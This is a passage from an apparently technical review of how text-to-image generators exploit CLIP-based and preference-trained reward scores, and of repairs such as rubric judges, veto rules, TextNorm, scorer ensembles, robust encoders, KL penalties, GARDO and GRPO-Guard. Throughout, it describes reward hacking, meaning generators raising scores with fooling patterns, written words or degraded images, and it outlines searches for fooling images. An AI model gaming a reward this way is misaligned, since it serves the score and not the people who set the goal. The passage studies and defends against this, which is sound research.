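Using the probability instead of a rating gives a continuous score, which helps avoid ties. When Kao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B rate images one at a time, it gave the same rating to both images in about 63% of pairs. It scored the preferred image higher in only 26.5% of pairs, compared with 59.4% when given both images together.

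Later methods use several questions per prompt. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models*, a language model turned 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt. A multimodal judge answers those that apply, and the reward is the share answered "yes". For "two red cups on a blue table", the questions could separately check the number of cups, both colours and the position, which CLIP's cosine similarity often does not reflect.

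Kao and colleagues' method, AutoRubric-T2I, uses general rules that apply to every prompt. It learns them from 256 human choices:

- **Proposing rules.** A multimodal model explains why people chose one image over the other, and turns the explanation into rules.
- **Scoring.** A judge estimates the probability that each image satisfies each rule.
- **Selecting.** A regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices and drops rules that add little.
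- **Refining.** The program looks for choices that the rules still predict wrongly and proposes new rules for them.

The reward is the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j\,P(\text{yes}\mid x,q,\text{rule}_j)$, with up to 20 rules. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, this method predicted 62.5% of human preferences with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge and 71.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. HPSv3 predicted 59.4% and CLIPScore predicted 52.6%.

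AutoRubric-T2I also worked better than HPSv3 as a reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 71.6 on TIIF and 62.7 on UniGenBench++ when trained with rules learned from HPSv3's data, higher than when trained with HPSv3 itself. In a small study, 30 people chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, and they picked the AutoRubric-T2I generator's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

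Because the rules are written in words, a developer can read them and remove bad ones. One learned set includes a rule that ranks composition and atmosphere above correct text and object counts if the image is much more attractive. The rule reflects a pattern in people's choices, so a scorer trained on those choices may contain the same bias in a form nobody can read.

Asking questions does not make a judge safe. A generator has already learned to write something that LLaVA read as the requested number of animals, and a list of questions covers only the faults that someone thought to include. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* therefore adds vetoes for exploits that its developers had already seen. One is garbled text that nobody requested. Another is photorealism in response to a request for a cartoon, which the judge detects by comparing the image with one from the untuned generator.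 If $z$ is an image's standardised preference score and $v$ equals 1 when the judge finds such a fault and 0 otherwise, the new score is

$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0)$$

A faulty image with a score of 1.5 gets zero, while one with a score of −0.5 keeps that score. Images earn no bonus for avoiding the fault, so training is less likely to teach the generator to fool the detector. After training with the full set of rewards and vetoes, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 Elo points in blind user votes, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the vetoes, which cover only known exploits.

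### What a judge costs

Kao and colleagues estimate how many arithmetic operations each kind of scorer needs per image. The last column gives each estimate as a multiple of the estimate for a CLIP-based scorer.

| Scorer | Calls per image | Operations per image | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based scorer | 1 | $1.5\times10^{11}$ | 1 |
| Preference-trained multimodal model | 1 | $2.4\times10^{13}$ | 160 |
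| Multimodal judge, one question | 1 | $2.6\times10^{13}$ | about 170 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, 20 rules | 20 | $5.1\times10^{14}$ | 3,400 |

These are calculations, not timings, but the times measured in the robot experiments of *Reward-Zero* also differed by a factor of about 400.

AutoRubric-T2I would need 800,000 calls to the judge for a training run with 10,000 prompts and four images each. Kao and colleagues estimate that 180,000 calls take 1.5 to 3 hours on four A6000 graphics cards, so 800,000 would take about 7 to 13 hours at that rate. The total computation for the run would increase by a factor of much less than 3,400, because generating the images and updating the generator also take computation.

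PickScore takes about as much compute to run as raw CLIP of the same size, and because its weights are public, developers can use it without collecting preference votes. The fact that raw CLIP needs no such votes therefore matters mainly when no existing preference-trained scorer suits the task.

### Rewards without preference labels

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* tries to get a better reward than CLIP's without collecting human preferences. It takes Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, and leaves its weights unchanged. The model reads an image, a prompt and a response. The program averages the model's internal vectors over the words of the response and multiplies the result by a list of learned weights:

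$$s=w^\top\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y}h_t$$

Here $y$ is the response, $|y|$ its length and $h_t$ the vector for word or word piece $t$, taken from a layer below the top of the network. For the smallest model, $w$ has only 2,048 numbers. This small scoring head is trained to rank a human-written caption above a damaged copy of it, such as one that changes a red fence to blue. A program makes most of the damaged copies by changing words, shuffling sentences or splicing in part of another caption. Human preference labels were used only to choose the layer.

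The paper also offers a simple argument for why damaged copies teach more than captions from other images, which are the wrong answers CLIP learns from. Suppose each caption has a topic $a$ and is either correct or incorrect, and a share $\eta$ of captions is correct whatever the topic. When the wrong answers are random captions, the ideal score compares how common a caption is for this image with how common it is overall. For a correct caption it is

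$$\log\frac{p(a\mid\text{image})\,\eta}{p(a)\,\eta}=\log\frac{p(a\mid\text{image})}{p(a)}$$

For an incorrect one, $1-\eta$ replaces $\eta$ and also cancels. Both captions therefore get the same score, which measures only whether the topic suits the image. Now suppose each wrong answer is a copy of the original with its correctness switched. If $\Delta$ is the score of the correct version minus that of the incorrect one, the average loss is

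$$-\eta\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-\eta)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

and its minimum is at $\Delta=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. With 90% of the original captions correct, the correct version scores about 2.2 higher. Real captions don't divide so neatly into topic and correctness, but an experiment fits the argument. Training only on captions from other images reached 99% accuracy on its own task, yet did slightly worse on a reward benchmark than the untrained model.

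The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, which tests how well scorers rank answers about images. GPT-4o scored 65.8%. The 32-billion-parameter version roughly matched GPT-4o on two other benchmarks. On one of these, Multimodal RewardBench 2, the same Qwen model scored higher when it simply acted as a judge (64.6% against 59.9%).

The head did well on benchmarks but was poor at selecting the most truthful of a model's captions. It ranked an original caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But when it selected one of 16 captions written by a model, the selected caption mentioned absent objects about as often as the model's default caption.

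The researchers then retrained the head on 3,462 pairs of the models' own right and wrong outputs, labelled by automatic checks. The share of selected captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower than the default, but accuracy on VL-RewardBench dropped from 67.9% to 61.5%. The researchers used the same check for absent objects to help label the training pairs and to measure the improvement, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

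The results for images were similar. For each of 160 difficult prompts, each method selected one of 12 pictures generated by Qwen-Image, and an object detector checked its choice. Random choices passed 76.5% of the time. Selecting with raw CLIP raised the pass rate by 3.0 percentage points. An 8-billion-parameter model with a head retrained on the detector's results raised it by 5.4 points over random choice (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3).

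These gains come from selecting outputs, not from training a generator. Tuning a chat model with DPO on pairs labelled by the automatic checks lowered the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object from 44.6% to 41.4%, but randomly ordered pairs lowered it about as much, to 41.2%. Pairs chosen by an 8-billion-parameter model with the original head lowered it to 39.0%, but also made the captions 7% shorter. Tuning Qwen-Image on selected pictures did not clearly improve its results on the difficult prompts.

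## Can the embedding score be made harder to exploit?

Several repairs make an embedding score harder to exploit, but no test found so far shows that a repaired CLIP score stays reliable while an image generator trains on it. Some repairs work against known fooling images but fail against new ones. Others have worked during training, but only with preference-trained scorers or in simple simulations.

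| Repair | What researchers have trained with it | Reward they used |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with wrong prompts (TextNorm) | Image generator | ImageReward and PickScore |
| Ensemble of scorers | Image generators | Various mixtures, some with raw CLIP |
| Comparison with a baseline text | Agents in simple simulations | Raw CLIP |
| Shifted image and text vectors | Nothing | – |
| Detector for fooling images | Nothing | – |
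| Adversarially trained encoder | Nothing, only single images | – |
| Smoothed reward | Image generators | Preference-trained scorers |
| Random crops | Nothing, only single images | – |
| Three-level reward | Image generator | CLIP and HPSv2 in a larger mixture |

### Comparing the prompt with similar wrong ones

TextNorm, which Kim and colleagues proposed along with their TIA2 benchmark, rewards an image for matching its prompt better than it matches similar but wrong prompts. For image $x$, prompt $q$ and wrong prompts $q_1,\dots,q_m$, the new score is

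$$r(x,q)=\frac{e^{s(x,q)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,q)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{s(x,q_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the original score and $\tau$ is a positive number. The smaller $\tau$ is, the more a small difference in $s$ matters.

For the prompt "a photo of two dogs", the wrong prompts could include "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". The table shows the effect with invented cosines and a $\tau$ of 0.01.

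| Image | Two dogs | Three dogs | Three cats | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| A with a pattern that adds 0.05 to every cosine | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Images A and B have the same raw score, but B is more clearly a picture of two dogs and gets a higher TextNorm score. The pattern raises A's raw score without changing its TextNorm score, so a generator would gain nothing by adding it. But TextNorm would not stop an exploit specific to the prompt, such as writing "two dogs" in the picture, which would probably raise the cosine for that prompt more than for the others. TextNorm also can't add information that the scorer lacks, and CLIP often can't distinguish two dogs from three.

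The wrong prompts have to be close to the right one. Kim and colleagues had a language model write them, using examples of mistakes that image generators often make. With PickScore as the original score, these prompts raised the average AUROC on TIA2 from 0.764 to 0.780, while using random prompts instead lowered it to 0.641. Adding a second scorer raised it to 0.822, so combining scorers helped more than the wrong prompts did.

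Kim and colleagues trained with a version of TextNorm that combined ImageReward and PickScore, not CLIP. They tuned the same generator as with raw CLIP, again by supervised training and by reinforcement learning. Three people compared 60 sets of four images from the TextNorm generator with sets from the untuned generator and from generators tuned on ImageReward or PickScore alone. After supervised training, the TextNorm generator won about twice as often as it lost on matching the prompt, and its image quality was similar or slightly better. After reinforcement learning, its advantage in matching the prompt was larger, but its image quality was lower.

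Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because they had adjusted TextNorm's settings on TIA2, where people judged mainly how well images matched their prompts. Another possible reason is that, under TextNorm's formula, an image's score does not change if poor quality lowers its original score by the same amount for every prompt. In that case, training does not discourage poor quality.

### Combining several scorers

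An ensemble can average the scores of $k$ scorers and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

$$r=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If two scorers give an image 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so with $\lambda=1$ the reward is 0.34. An image that gets 0.5 from both has a reward of 0.5. The penalty therefore lowers the reward for an exploit that works on only one scorer. Kim and colleagues used this penalty for the counting and mixed prompts and a plain average for prompts with two objects.

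Ensembles help only if the scorers make different mistakes. For the prompt "an apple and a deer", ImageReward gave a higher score to an image that people had rejected than to one they had accepted, but CLIP and PickScore ranked the two correctly. For "a book and a teddy bear", all three made the same mistake, so averaging their scores could not correct it.

Hong and colleagues found that combining several rewards only partly reduces reward hacking. A scorer that checks for a different kind of fault may add more protection than another scorer of the same kind. ArtifactReward added this kind of check for distorted objects, and the grammar head added one for captions. Disagreement between scorers can also be a warning sign. GARDO, a method from Liu and colleagues, is based on the idea that hacking often occurs where the reward model is most uncertain.

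### Comparing the goal with a baseline

In related robotics work, *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP to reward simulated agents for reaching a goal described in a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Its repair, goal-baseline regularisation, adds a second text that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot".

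Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be the vectors of the goal text, the baseline text and the current image, each of length one. Let $p$ be the point closest to $s$ on the straight line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

$$R=1-\tfrac12\lVert\alpha p+(1-\alpha)s-g\rVert^2=1-\tfrac12\lVert p-g\rVert^2-\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\lVert s-p\rVert^2$$

The second form holds because $s-p$ is perpendicular to the line. With $\alpha=0$, the reward is the ordinary cosine between image and goal. With $\alpha=0.5$, the part of the image vector off the line counts a quarter as much, and with $\alpha=1$ it does not count at all. The aim is to remove features unrelated to the change from baseline to goal, such as the background.

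With $\alpha=1$, the formula simplifies to

$$R=1-\frac{(h-d)^2}{4h},\qquad d=s\cdot g-s\cdot b,\quad h=1-g\cdot b$$

The reward then depends on the image only through $d$, the difference between its two cosines. A pattern that raises both cosines equally has no effect, just as in TextNorm. The reward also starts to fall once $d$ exceeds $h$, which could discourage some extreme images. But some relevant information may lie off the line, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a setting to adjust. They found that most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either endpoint.

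They tested the method in training on two simple tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a mountain. Most values of $\alpha$ led to success every time, but the car task worked only after they gave the scene realistic textures.

Their best-known results, on a simulated humanoid, used raw CLIP ($\alpha=0$). The humanoid learned five of eight tasks with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and doing the splits. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never managed "arms crossed" or "standing on one leg". One of the researchers judged the results. For kneeling, regularisation brought the reward closer to human labels on a fixed set of images, but the researchers did not show that it improved the humanoid's success rate.

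The size of the CLIP model made a large difference to kneeling:

| CLIP model, from smallest to largest | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RN50 | 0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 100% |

The reward's agreement with human labels improved steadily with model size, but the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. A modest gain in the reward's accuracy can therefore determine whether training works at all.

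This is encouraging for raw CLIP rewards, but a simulated humanoid has few ways to exploit them. It can change its pose, but it can't cover the image with a texture or write "kneeling" on the wall, as an image generator can. Rocamonde and colleagues leave robustness to optimisation pressure for future work.

### Moving the image and text vectors closer together

Freiberger and colleagues tried to protect CLIP by narrowing the modality gap. Let $\Delta$ be the average image vector minus the average text vector. They shifted every image vector $x_i$ and text vector $y_i$ as follows:

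$$x_i'=x_i-\lambda\Delta,\qquad y_i'=y_i+\lambda\Delta$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.25, which halves the distance between the two averages, because this kept CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images close to its original level. They then tested fooling images made against the original CLIP model and new ones made against the shifted model. The table shows the percentage of real photographs that each fooling image outscored.

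| Type of fooling image | Old image, original CLIP | Old image, shifted CLIP | New image, shifted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free pixels | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Edited picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| No gradient | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

The shift made the old images almost harmless, but a new search found an image that still outscored 63.2% of the photographs. The drop to 3.2% would matter for a search engine that has to block fooling images already in circulation. For training a generator with reinforcement learning, 63.2% is the more relevant figure. In each round, the generator produces new images, the shifted model scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more common. This is in effect a new search for errors that remain after the shift.

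Even that figure does not predict how often a generator would succeed, because a generator can't change every pixel freely but needs to match only one text at a time.

Freiberger and colleagues also tried retraining CLIP. They added random noise and a fooling image to every batch and trained the model to match both to a special label. They updated the fooling image throughout training as the model changed. Afterwards, CLIP gave low scores to noise and to the original fooling image, but a new search against the retrained model produced an image that scored about as well as real photographs.

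One response is to keep updating the scorer while the generator trains. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) does this with an adversarial reward, which learns to tell the generator's images from reference images. The paper reports better results across its tasks with a reward based on DINO, an image encoder, but DINO does not take text as input, so these results do not show that the approach would fix CLIP's image-text score.

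### Detecting fooling images

Another option is to leave the score unchanged and reject suspicious images. Freiberger and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell fooling images from ordinary ones, and it classified 99.01% of 10,000 test images correctly. Half of these were ordinary photographs, and the rest were photographs edited with the same search method as the training examples.

This result is comparable to the 3.2% because it concerns a known kind of fooling image. A result comparable to the 63.2% would require a new search for images that fool both CLIP and the detector, which the researchers did not run. If a developer used the detector to withhold rewards, exploits it missed would still earn rewards, and training would make them more common.

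False alarms are another problem. Even if the detector wrongly rejected only 1% of ordinary images, nearly all the images it rejected early in training could be harmless, because fooling images are rare at that stage.

Developers have used other detectors in training, including the vetoes in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. In that paper, one multimodal judge, Qwen3.6-27B, both checks images for known exploits and answers the checklist questions that make up part of the reward. An image that the judge misreads might pass both checks.

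### Training the encoder on altered images

Adversarial training teaches an encoder to resist small changes to its input. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, applied it to CLIP's image encoder $f$ and left the text encoder unchanged. In simplified form, their training minimises

$$\sum_{(x,c)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big(1-\cos(f(x+\delta),\,c)\big)$$

where $x$ is an image and $c$ the vector of its caption. The inner step finds the small change $\delta$ that most weakens the match between them. The outer step adjusts the encoder so that the altered image matches its caption again. The changes were very small, equivalent to about 1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

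After this training, following the encoder's gradient tends to add shapes and colours that a person would connect with the text, whereas plain CLIP's gradient adds meaningless patterns. Ganz and Elad tested the difference with CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts a set of curves until CLIP gives the drawing a high score. They made drawings for 100 prompts and had a separate CLIP model match each drawing to a prompt.

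| Encoder used for drawing | Correct without random crops and distortions | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 1% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | 32% | 72% |

Adversarial training helped a lot when the program scored only a single view of the drawing. But random crops and distortions helped plain CLIP even more, and with them the two encoders performed almost equally well on this test.

CLIPAG's training also mainly teaches the encoder not to give good images low scores, whereas reward hacking depends on bad images with high scores. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) addresses this with a second model, CLIP-JEM. During training, a program starts with random pixels and changes them to raise the model's score for a caption. The encoder then learns to score the result below the real image for that caption. This repeats throughout training, so the encoder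 is trained on new exploits as it changes.

They compared the scores of well-edited photographs with those of pure noise, before and after an attack that could change each pixel by at most 2 out of 255. The attack was designed to lower the photographs' scores and raise those of the noise.

| Input | Plain CLIP | Plain CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
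| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

The attack reversed plain CLIP's ranking but barely changed CLIP-JEM's scores. A harder test is to run a new search against the repaired encoder, starting with random pixels and maximising its score. Ganz and Elad measured the resulting images by FID, a distance from real photographs, so lower is better. Without crops, a CLIPAG encoder produced images with an FID of 82.0. A CLIP-JEM encoder of the same size reached 26.7, but GLIDE, an actual image generator, had 12.2.

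The evidence for resistance to noise-like exploits is therefore stronger for CLIP-JEM than for the shifted vectors. CLIP-JEM doesn't fix CLIP's other weaknesses, however. On a test of spatial relations, images made with CLIP-JEM scored between 0.03 and 0.08, compared with 0.13 for Stable Diffusion 2. Ganz and Elad also used CLIP-JEM to guide existing generators, but they did not train a generator's weights on its score.

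### Newer robust encoders

Most later work on robust versions of CLIP measures how well they classify images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. TeCoA trains the image encoder to classify altered images correctly, using class names as the texts. FARE trains the encoder to give an altered image nearly the same vector as the original, without using texts or labels. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer descriptions to create the altered images, and this improved the balance between accuracy and robustness.

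The protection is still partial. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trained encoders on altered web images paired with their original captions instead of class names. Averaged over 14 datasets, one of these encoders classified 56% of ordinary images correctly, but 34% under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 1 out of 255. The edited fooling pictures in the CLIPMasterPrints study had changes of up to 15 out of 255.

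Making an encoder robust to attacks can also make it less accurate on images that haven't been attacked. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests on natural variations in images. Used as a reward, such an encoder might be harder for a generator to exploit but also less accurate at ranking outputs that don't exploit it.

Captioning models exploit the score through the text they write, so a robust image encoder is not enough. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains a text encoder to resist small changes in spelling and combines it with a FARE image encoder. The paper tests the text encoder in image generators, where it encodes the prompt. A text encoder that resists a changed letter or two would not necessarily stop a captioning model from adding "motion stance ear stance" to the end of a sentence.

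Robust encoders may also help developers check a reward before training. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) searches for images that a robust encoder associates with a given prompt, and the results are clear enough for a person to interpret. A developer could use such a search to see what kinds of images would score highly.

### Smoothing the score without retraining the scorer

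Building a fully robust reward model for human preferences is impractical, according to *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, because it would take a larger model and more labelled data. Its alternative is to reward an image by the lowest score found among slightly altered versions of it:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\approx r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right)$$

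The approximation takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. A slight change removes much of the reward from an image that scores highly only because of a precise pixel pattern, but an image with a more stable score keeps most of its reward. The method also makes small changes to the generator's weights.

The researchers checked the idea by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measuring how far the score dropped under small pixel changes. Larger drops correlated with lower PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67) scores. All these measures could have changed together as training went on, so the correlations don't prove that sharp peaks in the score caused the damage. The experiments that trained on the smoothed reward are better evidence, though they used preference-trained scorers rather than raw CLIP. Smoothing also can't help with a horse that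 stands beside the grass instead of eating it, because small pixel changes don't alter the arrangement.

Random crops, as in VQGAN-CLIP, work on a similar principle, because an exploit has to raise the average score over many views of the image. They should lower the scores of fooling images, since blurring one patch of these images lowers their scores considerably. But Freiberger and colleagues made those images without random crops, and someone could run a new search with the crops included to look for a pattern that scores highly across them. The fooling image made with Stable Diffusion's decoder was less sensitive to blurring than the other two types, and many image generators use a similar decoder.

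High scores under random crops do not guarantee realistic images either. With crops and distortions, images from Ganz and Elad's CLIPAG encoder had a higher CLIP score than those from CLIP-JEM (33.4 against 31.7, multiplied by 100) but a much worse FID (47.6 against 26.7).

Averaging scores over crops could also reward the wrong layout. For the prompt "a dog to the left of a cat", a crop of the left half may contain no cat, so a generator could raise its average score by placing both animals in the middle or repeating them across the picture. An experiment on a generator would have to check for these layouts as well as for unwanted textures.

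### Rounding the reward

In AR-GRPO, Yuan and colleagues added rounded CLIP and HPSv2 scores to the reward, with three possible levels of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. With rounding, a generator gains nothing from a small increase in a score unless the increase moves it to the next level.

GRPO weakens this protection. Suppose the boundary between two levels is at 0.290. The earlier group of four images, with scores of 0.281, 0.285, 0.288 and 0.292, would then receive rounded rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If this were the only reward, the last image would have an advantage of 1.73, compared with 1.36 without rounding. Training would favour that image more strongly, even though the underlying scores were the same. If all four scores fell within one level, there would be no training signal, even if one image was better.

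Yuan and colleagues also kept the original continuous scores in the reward, so small score increases still raised the reward. They did not run the same training without the rounded scores, so it is unknown whether rounding delayed the reward hacking that appeared late in training.

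## Can training be limited so that the score stays useful?

Limits on training can delay exploitation and reduce the damage, but researchers have tested most of them only with other reward functions. The evidence on raw CLIP is mixed and mainly concerns KL penalties and early stopping. These limits do not correct the score, so a developer also needs a way to notice when a higher score no longer means better outputs.

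### KL penalties in practice

In theory, a high enough price for leaving the reference model keeps rare fooling images rare. In practice, a developer has to estimate the distance and choose the price. Jena and colleagues use a penalty based on an upper bound on the divergence. It adds up how far apart the two generators' predictions are at each denoising step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,q)-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,q)\rVert^2$$

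Here $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the noise that the tuned generator and the reference model predict in the partly denoised image $x_t$.

An early demonstration that a penalty can work comes from Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*. Their method generates two images, $a$ and $b$, for the same prompt and trains the generator towards

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}=\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

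where the probabilities cover the whole sequence of denoising steps. The best generator under a KL penalty satisfies this equation for every pair, so reducing the squared difference between the two sides builds the penalty into training.

In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was tuned on 45 animal names with a reward for visual appeal that does not depend on the prompt. A generator could therefore stop drawing the right animal without losing any reward. DDPO, which had no penalty for departing from the original model, produced similar images for every animal, and so did PRDP with a weak penalty ($\beta$ = 0.1). With a stronger penalty ($\beta$ = 10), PRDP still drew the right animals and improved their visual appeal. The experiment did not use a raw CLIP reward, which is largely insensitive to counts and spatial relations, so it does not show whether a penalty would preserve those.

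A $\beta$ that works in one project may fail in another. When Deng and colleagues trained on HPSv2, they used a $\beta$ of 0.00003, more than 300,000 times smaller, partly because the two rewards have different scales. Jena and colleagues trained two generators on PickScore. The larger one, Stable Diffusion XL, produced good images at a penalty strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. They tried eight strengths, and each run took 32 hours of computing time on an H100 graphics card.

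The results with raw CLIP are less encouraging. Kim and colleagues used a penalty, but their generators still deteriorated when training went too far. In captioning, strengthening DiCO's pull towards the reference model kept more overlap with human captions but reduced the gain in CLIPScore. Xue and colleagues left the penalty out of DanceGRPO because it made little difference in their trials. A weak penalty or a short run could explain that result, so it does not show that penalties are useless.

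### Early stopping

Stopping early is the simplest limit, and it has worked with raw CLIP, avoiding most of the damage in Ba and colleagues' CLIP-only run.

It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward keeps rising while the images get worse. A number of steps that is safe with one reward can also be too many with another. *GRPO-Guard* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards and tracked an average of three outside image-quality scores. That average was 12% below its starting value after 480 steps with a reward for accurate text, but still 16% above it after 1,020 steps with PickScore.

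### GARDO: penalising only doubtful scores

A penalty that prevents exploitation can also hold back useful learning. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts for ten. The untuned generator drew the right number 1% of the time. Training raised this to 28% without a penalty, but only to 9% with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.04. GARDO therefore applies the penalty only to images with doubtful scores, much as CLIP-DPO's filters removed doubtful pairs.

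To find these images, GARDO compares the training reward with two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. Its measure of doubt is

$$U(x)=w(x)-\frac{w_1(x)+w_2(x)}{2}$$

where $w(x)$ is the share of the batch that image $x$ beats on the training reward, and $w_1(x)$ and $w_2(x)$ are the shares it beats on the other two scorers. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 20% on the others has a doubt of 0.70. At the start of training, the penalty applies to the 10% of images with the most doubt. This share then changes gradually as the average level of doubt rises or falls.

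GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator when the divergence passes a threshold, or after at most 100 training steps. The penalty then limits divergence from this newer reference instead of from the original model.

To preserve variety, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar other image for the same prompt. It measures this distance with the image encoder DINOv3. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so being unusual does not help a bad image.

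The table shows results after 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. Diversity is the average DINOv3 distance between images for the same prompt, and CLIPScore appears to be the cosine similarity multiplied by 100. In the third and fourth rows, the researchers also stopped dividing GRPO's advantages by the standard deviation.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
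| None (starting point) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 28.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 | 28.4 |
| No penalty, no division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 | 28.5 |
| Penalty on every image, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 | 28.6 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 | 29.4 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and avoided most of the fall in HPSv3. Penalising every image protected HPSv3 better but left GenEval at 0.81. With text accuracy as the reward, GARDO reached 0.92 after 600 steps, compared with 0.93 without a penalty. Its HPSv3 score was 9.75, compared with 8.11 without a penalty.

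Some of the measurements are biased towards GARDO because they use the same models as its training. The paper measures diversity with DINOv3, which GARDO also uses to reward diversity. Two of the paper's outside scores, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, come from the scorers that decide which images to penalise. HPSv3 is a fairer test because it is not used in training. The advantage in diversity also depends on the training method. When He and colleagues combined GARDO with DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement learning method, diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6.

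Replacing the reference model is also risky because each replacement lets the generator move further from the original, and many small moves could add up to a large one. In a longer run on text accuracy, the HPSv3 score fell slightly, from 9.75 at step 600 to 9.51 at step 1,400.

He et al. used GenEval, text accuracy and HPSv2 as training rewards, not raw CLIP scores. GARDO would work with CLIP only if its two other scorers gave low scores to images that exploit CLIP. One of them, the aesthetic predictor, takes CLIP's image vectors as input, so it may share some of CLIP's errors.

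### GRPO-Guard: making clipping work

GRPO is meant to limit each update by clipping $\rho$, the factor by which a choice's probability has changed. *GRPO-Guard* found that this often fails for image generators. Let $d$ be how far training has shifted the centre of the distribution at one denoising step, $\kappa$ the size of the random noise added there, and $z$ the standard random draw that produced the image. Then

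$$\log\rho=-\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{2\kappa^2}-\frac{d\cdot z}{\kappa}$$

The first term is never positive and the second averages zero, so the average of $\log\rho$ is below zero. Choices that training should make more probable therefore rarely reach the upper clipping limit. In the paper's measurements of Flow-GRPO, none reached it, so clipping never restrained increases in their probability.

The correction removes the first term and the effect of the noise size:

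$$\log\hat\rho=\kappa\left(\log\rho+\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{2\kappa^2}\right)=-d\cdot z$$

This averages zero, so both clipping limits can take effect. The method also makes gradient sizes more even across denoising steps, reducing the difference from a factor of about 20 to 2.5.

The table compares ordinary training with the corrected version after the same number of steps. Image quality is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untuned generator scores 1.

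| Generator and reward | Reward, ordinary | Reward, corrected | Quality, ordinary | Quality, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The correction improved quality in all five comparisons with almost no change in the reward. People who compared images from the GenEval and text runs also preferred the corrected version. The corrected runs used a lower learning rate, which may explain part of the benefit. None of the runs used raw CLIP. The researchers say the method can't eliminate hacking caused by flaws in the reward.

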